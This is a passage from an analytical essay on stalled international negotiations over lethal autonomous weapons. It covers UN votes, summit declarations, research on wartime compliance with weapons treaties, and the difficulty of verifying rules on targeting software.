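Austria argued that without common rules each government will interpret the law in its own way, and that these differences could undermine it. The disputes over what counts as an attack in cyber operations support this argument. New Zealand added that a treaty would set shared obligations and last longer than a policy. The American record on landmines and drone strikes shows how quickly a policy can change.

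Several delegations answered the request for more time. Norway said states could settle the open questions during the negotiations, with specialists' help. Austria noted that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the September text at the last minute, and predicted that another round of discussion would resolve nothing. Panama suggested that if states only repeated the old mandate, the experts should meet for no more than five days a year. The ICRC's delegate said the mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done" and the next step was to write the instrument.

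The treaty's supporters want different things. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for a one-year negotiation, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Norway and Switzerland would combine binding rules with guidelines. France said it could accept a negotiating mandate but was ready to work towards one that everyone could support. Most supporters agree on two tiers, banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, but the September report leaves open which weapons belong in each tier.

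The Philippines objected to treating the question as mainly one for the great military powers. The objection partly answers Singapore, since the states most likely to face these weapons without owning them also have an interest in the rules. But it does not show how a treaty would restrain the army of a state that refused to join.

### Votes, summits and declarations

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block its resolutions, but they are not binding. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons, in December 2023, passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The second, on 2 December 2024, passed by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions (Perrin 2025, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*). Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The second resolution mentioned the two-tier approach and led to consultations in New York in May 2025, which were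 open to states outside the CCW. In December 2025 the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, which had supported the earlier resolutions, voted against. In autumn 2026, 163 states voted in favour.

These votes overstate support for a treaty. A state can vote for a resolution that expresses concern and encourages talks without accepting any limit on its weapons. Only 76 states, fewer than half of the 163, had called for negotiations two months earlier. But that number has grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states called for urgent action (Creutz, 2026, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*).

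Governments have also met at a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which cover decision-support software as well as weapons. The summit texts are voluntary. Both the United States and China endorsed the declaration of the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 countries, including the United States but not China, supported a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the final document, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Neither the United States nor China signed. The document was meant to turn the ideas of the earlier summits into practical measures, which may be one reason support fell.

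The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. These states agree to conduct legal reviews of weapons, test them, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that passage in the November 2023 revision. Russia and China have not endorsed the declaration. Its measures resemble those in the American directive on autonomous weapons, so the United States had to change little to follow it.

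A year later, in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to China's account of the talks, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Involvement is also a weak requirement, since an officer who launches an autonomous drone and never sees its target is involved in the decision.

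### Routes around the consensus rule

States that want a treaty can use Article 8 of the CCW, under which any party may propose a new protocol and the UN has to convene a conference if a majority of the parties agree. Panama raised this little-known procedure in September, referring to a working paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore on the options. The 70 parties that support negotiations are a majority of the 128. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the convention, by consensus, so Russia or the United States could probably still block it.

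A second possibility is the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The Assembly also opened the talks that led to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. A majority there could decide in advance that negotiators may adopt a text by a two-thirds vote. All UN members could take part, so opponents could seek a weaker text, but they could not veto a strong one.

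Supporters could also negotiate among themselves outside the CCW, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. They would need a government willing to host the talks and others willing to draft the text. Human Rights Watch recommended in 2021 moving to another forum if the CCW stalled, and Løvold concluded in November 2026 that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue it elsewhere.

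Many governments oppose leaving the CCW, including some that want a treaty. South Africa supports a negotiating mandate but warned at a meeting in September that splitting the talks among several forums would deepen divisions. South Korea and India also objected to parallel tracks. Russia, which had done the most to prevent negotiations in Geneva, told the same meeting that the CCW was the best possible platform and that discussing the weapons anywhere else would be counterproductive.

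States can still start talks elsewhere before 2028, but the new mandate gives undecided governments a reason to wait, and a coalition that left now would begin without them.

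## What makes states keep a weapons rule, and how military AI compares

A treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia and the United States did not join would be useful only if its members kept it during war. Political scientists have measured how often states at war keep such promises, and lawyers have tried to work out which weapons states will agree to limit.

### What the statistics show

Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, studied all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that states that had joined the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians than states that had not. This was also true of democracies that had joined and of states whose enemy had joined too. The kind of war mattered much more. States killed significantly more civilians in wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas, long wars and wars with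 expansive aims. They conclude that governments kill enemy civilians when they expect it to force an early surrender or damage war production.

This result concerns only the deliberate killing of civilians, and the ban on that is probably the hardest rule to keep. The Hague and Geneva Conventions also contained few rules on bombing, so a state could ratify them without giving up air raids on cities.

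James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, built a broader dataset. It covers wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the 1991 Gulf War and nine areas of the law, including gas, prisoners, bombing and conduct at sea. For each pair of enemies, researchers rated how grave and how frequent each side's violations were, using historians' accounts where possible. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, reports on 947 cases. In 41 per cent the researchers found no violations, and in 32 per cent only minor ones or infrequent major ones. Major violations were frequent in 21 per cent, and in the remaining 6 per cent the state in effect ignored the rule.

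The subject of the rule made the largest difference to compliance. States kept the rules on gas best, followed by those on ceasefires, conduct at sea, bombing, cultural property, the wounded, prisoners and, last, civilians. Morrow explains the order by how easily individuals can break each rule on their own. Soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders issue it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a civilian. The enemy may also mistake such individual crimes for policy and retaliate. The ranking needs some caution because researchers counted a state as keeping the gas rules if no specialist source reported that it had used gas, even if it owned none. They also counted each pair of enemies as one case, however large their war was, which may help explain why bombing ranks so high.

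The two sides usually behaved alike, with ratings that differed by no more than one of the four levels in more than 90 per cent of cases. When both had ratified the relevant treaty, each responded more strongly to the other's violations, and full compliance was somewhat more likely. The two sides' combined record was worst in wars where only one had ratified. Ukraine is in this position over landmines, because it joined the treaty banning them and Russia did not.

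Morrow found that on the subjects commanders control most closely, both sides fully complied in 57 per cent of cases when both had ratified a treaty and in 37 per cent when neither had. Part of this gap reflects the subject rather than ratification, because Morrow treats bombing as having no treaty, which puts every bombing case in the second group.

Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, found that democracies that ratified a treaty were more likely to comply, while ratification made no difference to other governments. Democracies that had not ratified behaved worst of all, and leaving out bombing reduces this effect by only about a third. Democratic governments thus seem to respond more to legal commitments than to a general sense of decency, perhaps because voters and courts can hold them to a promise. Morrow's book *Order within Anarchy* (2014) adds that violations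 tend to come early in a war, as they did with the submarine rules in 1939.

*Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's book, describes the book's clearest illustration. About 4 per cent of the Western soldiers in German camps died in the Second World War, against 57 per cent of the Soviet ones. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the treaties on prisoners, but the Soviet Union had not. The contrast fits Morrow's theory, but Nazi leaders also planned the eastern war as a racial war of destruction and would probably have starved Soviet prisoners even if the Soviet Union had ratified the treaties. Chilton adds that the data cover only wars between states, which have become less common than civil wars. Nearly every state has now joined the Geneva Conventions, so membership no longer shows which states intend to comply.

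Later studies looked for enforcement by other states. Prorok and Appel (2014), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, reanalysed the wars of 1900 to 2003 and found that ratifiers were more likely to spare civilians if they had strong democratic allies, trading partners and fellow members of international organisations. Appel and Prorok (2019), in *Third-Party Actors and the Intentional Targeting of Civilians in War*, found that belligerents killed fewer civilians when the ratifiers among their allies and trading partners were stronger. These results qualify the bleak finding of 2006 by suggesting that a treaty works when a state that matters to the belligerent has also joined it. A small state that buys arms from members of a treaty on autonomous weapons might therefore hesitate to break it, but Russia and the United States have much less to fear from the disapproval of Austria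 or New Zealand.

### The selection problem

States choose which treaties to join, so members and non-members differ before a treaty has any effect. Suppose that 70 of 100 governments have no wish to use a certain weapon and 30 do. A ban is joined by 68 of the first group and 4 of the second, and it leads 3 of those 4 to give up the weapon. Of the 72 members, 71 (99 per cent) now comply, while only 2 of the 28 non-members (7 per cent) refrain from using the weapon. The ban changed the conduct of only three governments, raising the number that refrain from 70 to 73, so comparing members with non-members greatly overstates its effect.

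*Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons 2009), a review of the research, lists selection as one of the field's main weaknesses, meaning that governments may join the treaties they already intend to follow. Statistical controls help only if researchers can measure what made a government join, and no dataset records a government's private plans for its next war.

The same problem affects the choice of weapons to ban. Watts suggests that the bans on gas, germs and fragments that X-rays cannot detect may owe as much to the weapons' limited usefulness as to the suffering they cause. If states mostly ban weapons they can do without, successful bans don't show whether states would keep a ban on a weapon they wanted.

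Better evidence comes from governments that gave up weapons. The United States cancelled a laser rifle that its army had ordered, and Britain scrapped cluster munitions that it had recently fired in Iraq. Finland and Poland together destroyed about two million landmines, though they later left the treaty banning them. Each government acted against a military preference already on record, so selection alone cannot explain the change.

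In Morrow's theory, the selection problem is part of the explanation, because a treaty works partly by revealing which governments will accept a limit, so that their enemies know what to expect. The data on reservations, the exceptions that a state attaches when it joins, fit this idea. Non-democracies that had lodged a reservation to a treaty broke it more often than those that had not, while for democracies a reservation made no significant difference. Chilton concludes that advocates should not bully states into joining, because an enemy learns nothing from a forced signature. The same applies to the proposed treaty on autonomous weapons. A ban with 160 members, most of them without the weapons, would reveal little about the few armies likely to use them.

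### Watts's six criteria

Watts compared about a dozen attempts to limit weapons and concluded that six traits of a weapon affect how willing states are to accept a rule. Effectiveness probably matters most. States rarely give up a weapon that wins wars or reaches enemies that no other weapon can. For example, flame weapons can reach soldiers deep inside a bunker. Despite long campaigns against these weapons, the law restricts their use near civilians but allows them against troops.

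Novelty is an unreliable guide to whether states will restrict a weapon. Armies readily accept weapons that resemble older ones, as the missile resembles the catapult, and are quicker to restrict unfamiliar ones such as gas. But submarines and nuclear weapons were also unfamiliar, and they proved hard to restrict. Deployment is a better guide, since governments give up weapons more easily before their forces have bought them and trained with them. Medical compatibility also matters, in that rules come more easily for weapons whose injuries army surgeons cannot treat, such as those from undetectable fragments, than for weapons that cause ordinary trauma.

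A disruptive weapon threatens the existing order of military power. In the twelfth century a Church council banned the crossbow, which let a common soldier kill a knight, but armies kept using it. Watts counts disruptiveness as a strong sign that a rule will fail. Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy (2021), in *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law*, infer from the same criterion that strong powers have been willing to regulate weapons that threaten their position. Both can be true because the strongest powers want such limits and the states that would gain from the weapon refuse them, as France did when Britain tried to abolish submarines.

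The last trait, notoriety, is the public's dislike of a weapon. Campaigners can create it, as they did for landmines, which armies had deployed in huge numbers and found useful.

Watts concedes that politics, timing and personalities may outweigh all six traits. He also accepts that states can refuse to ban a weapon and still agree to limit its use. The more serious weakness is that he drew the traits from the cases they explain, so their fit with those cases proves little. A fair test needs a weapon whose regulation was still undecided when Watts applied the traits to it.

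### Inspections that reveal too much

Two rivals that both build up their arms often end up no safer and much poorer, so both would gain from an agreement to stop, but they seldom make one. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) explain this by the problem of inspection. An agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but inspectors who see that much may also learn where a state is weak. If catching cheating takes more inspection than a state can safely allow, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the arms races between the world wars and in the Cold War.

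Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, extend the argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They ask how easily an outsider can distinguish the two uses, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Agreements are hardest when military uses are hard to distinguish and the technology is widely embedded, because inspectors then need to look more closely and doing so exposes more secrets. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has no civilian use, so Washington and Moscow could count silos from space. Software that recognises vehicles in video is useful to both a traffic department and a drone unit, and runs on the same chips for both.

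According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control between adversaries possible. This is some reason to think the present refusals may not be permanent.

### The cases side by side

The table applies these ideas to the main cases since 1868. Its judgements of military value rely on hindsight; few governments knew in 1907 what aircraft would do.

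| Weapon | Route | Military value | Ease of checking | Reciprocity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive and expanding bullets, 1868 and 1899 | New instruments | Low between armies | Fairly easy, from wounds and ammunition | First rules applied only between members | Mostly kept |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1936 | Old rule restated in a treaty | High | Easy, sinkings are visible | Each side cited the other's breaches | Abandoned in weeks or hours |
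| Bombing of cities, to 1945 | Old rules and an unratified draft | High, as air forces saw it | Damage visible, intent disputed | Restraint until 1940, then escalation | Not kept |
| Nuclear weapons | Extension | Very high as a deterrent | Use is unmistakable | Very strong | No use since 1945, reasons disputed |
| Gas, 1925 | New instrument on use | Moderate | Use detectable, stocks unchecked | Strong between armed equals | Kept where both could retaliate, broken against Ethiopia and China |
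| Chemical weapons, 1993 | New instrument on possession | Low for strong armies | Good, with inspectors | Ban holds even after an enemy attack | Declared stocks destroyed, Syria cheated |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | New instrument on possession | Doubtful | Very hard | Ban holds regardless of the enemy | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | New instrument | Modest | Hard, no inspectors | Little | No known use |
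| Antipersonnel mines, 1997 | New instrument outside the CCW | High on a long land front | Fair, through reports and researchers | Ban holds even against outsiders | 55 million destroyed, five members left |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | New instrument outside the CCW | High for artillery | Fair | Ban holds even against outsiders | Members complied, main users never joined |
| Cyber operations | Extension | High | Very hard, attackers hide | Weak | Agreement on principle, not content |
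| Armed drones | Extension | High | Strikes visible, targets' status often not | Weak, many targets had no drones | Rules on targets disputed |

New instruments have a better record than old rules, but this is weak evidence about which route works better, because states wrote most of the successful instruments for weapons of low or modest value. The two gas treaties and the mine ban are the most instructive cases, because they cover weapons that armies valued enough to stockpile.

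Visibility alone did not protect merchant ships or cities. Checking has mattered most for getting rid of stocks in peacetime.

### Three kinds of military AI

In *Autonomous weapons* (2016), Watts applied the criteria to weapons whose regulation was still undecided. He found signs of both tolerance and resistance, but judged the resistance stronger, especially because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be. He thought states were unlikely to accept a specific rule or an early ban "in the immediate future".

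Ten years later there is no treaty, and in November 2026 states agreed only to draft an instrument of undecided legal force. The forecast was right, although it was a fairly safe one for a forum that needs consensus. Watts's reason fits less well now, because since the war in Ukraine the obstacle has been demand for the weapons more than doubt about them. American opposition hardened over the same years, as the theory would predict, but a change of president may explain that equally well. Because 76 states have publicly supported negotiations, the forecast holds best for the governments that expect to use the weapons.

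Reeves and colleagues, who taught law at West Point, went through the criteria one by one and also expected regulation to fail. They noted that the method is difficult to apply because "autonomous weapons" covers missile defences, drones and aircraft, which may score quite differently. The next table therefore separates weapons that target people, weapons limited to objects such as tanks and radars, and software that proposes targets. "Helps" means that the trait makes a specific rule easier to agree on and keep.

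| Trait | Weapons that target people | Weapons limited to objects | Decision-support software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Hinders | Hinders a ban | Hinders |
| Novelty | Mixed | Hinders a ban | Hinders |
| Deployment | Helps, for now | Hinders a ban | Hinders |
| Medical compatibility | Hinders | Hinders | Does not apply |
| Disruptiveness | Mixed | Mixed | Hinders |
| Notoriety | Helps | Little effect | Mixed |
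| Ease of checking | Poor | Fair for some sensors | Very poor |
| Reciprocity | Possible but fragile | Possible | Weak |

Weapons that target people are the best candidates for a ban. Few armies openly field them, the public dislikes them, and the ICRC has already proposed a rule that specifically covers them. Strong states also have a selfish reason to support a ban, since cheap weapons of this kind would be useful to armed groups. Reeves and colleagues cite a study that found the Islamic State group used modified commercial drones in between 60 and more than 100 bombing attacks a month in Iraq and Syria in 2017.

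The main argument against a ban is that the weapons are militarily useful. Drone pilots in Ukraine already hunt individual soldiers, and an army that loses its radio links to jamming has a strong reason to automate that task. Landmines are useful too, and a ban on these weapons might follow the same course as the landmine ban, with wide membership and good compliance until a member faces a large enemy that never joined. The weapons would cause ordinary blast and fragment wounds, so the medical argument that helped the case against blinding lasers would not apply.

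Retaliation could support a ban, because each side's infantry would suffer if the other side broke it. But retaliation works only if each side can recognise a violation. Wreckage seldom shows whether a pilot or a program selected the target, and a faulty program meant to attack trucks might attack people instead. Commanders decide whether to issue autonomous weapons, as they do with gas, so soldiers cannot easily break the rule on their own. Morrow's finding about confusion still applies, however, because software errors could set off reprisals for violations that nobody ordered, as undisciplined soldiers did in the older data.

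Weapons that target only objects are better suited to limits on use than to a ban. Armies have had them for decades and see them as descendants of guided missiles. Rules on the type of target, the area and the duration would mostly write down what careful armies already do with systems such as Harpy and Phalanx. Armies would probably comply, but largely because they already behave this way, which is the selection problem. Such a rule would prove useful only later, if a losing army wanted to send the same weapons into a city and its officers or allies objected because of the rule.

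Decision-support software does worst on almost every trait. It resembles ordinary staff work, armies already rely on it, and it favours states with the most data and computing power, which have little reason to limit it. Any officer who approves targets too quickly can break the rule on precautions, so individuals have many opportunities to violate it. The enemy sees a strike but not the target list behind it, so it cannot retaliate specifically for careless use of the software. No government is seriously proposing a treaty on it, and the talks in Geneva concern weapons. For now, existing law is the only binding restraint, and armies have to enforce it on themselves.

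### Checking a rule on software

An example from Anderson and colleagues shows why inspectors would struggle. A robot might find a threat and wait for a soldier to approve the shot. The next version might fire unless the soldier vetoes it, and a later one might ask for permission only if it expects civilian harm above a set level. Anderson and colleagues call the last step to autonomy "very thin and, in practice, unstable". The three robots might look the same from the outside, because the change is in the software. A state could also show inspectors one version and load another the next day.

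In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking conduct instead of equipment by having each weapon record its sensor data and the human command behind every attack. To protect secrets, the army would keep the record and give a treaty body only its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. Any later change to the file would produce a different code. If somebody alleged that a machine had chosen the target, the army could show inspectors the original record, and they could recompute the code to confirm that nobody had altered it.

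The scheme answers part of Coe and Vaynman's problem, because inspectors would see only the attacks in dispute, but it has considerable limits. A fingerprint proves that a record has not changed since the army deposited it, not that the record was true. An army could leave out an attack, or log the approval of an officer who never looked at the screen. A drone that loses its link may have no command to record after launch. A government that has decided to break the rule can refuse to hand over the file.

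For some weapons limited to attacking objects, the hardware provides firmer evidence of that limit. An engineer can examine the seeker of a munition that homes on radar signals and confirm that it cannot follow a person on foot, whatever its software. Examining a camera cannot confirm this, because the same camera works with software trained on tanks or on people. Checks on sensors would therefore work best for the weapons that worry campaigners least.

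Even the supplier of decision-support software may know little about how a military uses it, as Anthropic knew little about the Pentagon's use of its model. A foreign inspector would start out knowing less. To judge whether officers had checked each target, the inspector would need access to intelligence files, which few governments would give even to an ally.

Some authors accept these limits and propose rules that are easier to check. GovAI's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Need to be Regulated* proposes controls on the spread of the technology, such as safeguards against copying software and restrictions on transferring sophisticated hardware. States already run export controls of this kind. GovAI concedes that nobody can prevent independent development of basic systems, so these controls would not keep armed groups from getting the cheap drones they want. Zając (2022), in *Beyond Deadlock*,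 looks for narrower rules that respect military necessity and could win broad consent, and suggests regional limits as a stricter option. A regional ban would suit areas where no member expects to fight a major power, so it would have the same selection problem.

### The arguments over the route

Supporters of a ban prefer it to limits on use because a rule without exceptions is clearer and harder to argue away. Morrow expected clear rules to make states respond more strongly to violations, but found surprisingly little effect when both sides had ratified. This is weak evidence against the value of clarity, since only ten of those cases involved conduct whose legality was in real dispute. A stronger argument for bans is that member states destroy their stocks. Violations tend to come early in a war, and an army that has no mines cannot lay them in the first week. Compared with limits on use,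 a ban on possession adds less protection for autonomous weapons than it did for mines or gas, because a state that deletes a targeting program can reload it within hours, and the drones that carried it will still be in service for other tasks.

Limits on use can bind more of the important armies than bans do, as the 1996 protocol on mines did. States outside the main coalition have also come closer to accepting limits on autonomous weapons than any other kind of rule. The submarine rules failed because they removed most of the weapon's advantage but left it in service, and limits on autonomous weapons could fail the same way. A rule that weapons may attack only radars or tanks would be a small handicap in open country, but a rule that an officer must approve every strike would be a serious one where jamming is heavy, and would probably fail there first.

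The choice between a slow treaty and a vague existing rule partly depends on how fast the weapons spread. Reeves and colleagues argue that states lose influence over a technology once it is cheap and widely available, and that there may be little time to write rules. Those who prefer existing law answer that it already applies and that a treaty written too early may regulate the wrong thing. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer accepts that regulation is hard because it requires new diplomatic language and armies value autonomy in weapons, but still considers regulation imperative. Treaties can be quick, as the mine ban was, but a forum that dropped the consensus rule would probably lose the states that use the rule to block a text.

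Morrow's data give qualified support for a treaty. Democracies behaved worst on subjects where they had accepted no treaty, mainly bombing, but they had no treaty on bombing partly because they wanted to bomb. States have also relied on existing law for autonomous weapons for more than ten years without agreeing on limits to duration, area or error rates.

Talks can also clarify the law without producing a treaty. If Morrow is right that negotiations show what states will accept, Chilton's suggestion to negotiate over new technologies such as drones makes sense even when agreement is unlikely. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the Geneva talks, reported in its *March 2025 E-News* (2025) that delegations left that month's session with a clearer idea of the reasons behind one another's positions, and found some of the reasons "quite problematic". The experts later agreed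 on a working definition of autonomous weapons, which any new forum could use.

However, knowing an opponent's position does not restrain that opponent, and failed talks can damage existing law if governments later cite the experts' deletions. The 1923 air rules are the strongest example in favor of patience, since the negotiators of 1977 could build on them, but nobody had first deleted the main 1923 rules from a consensus text.
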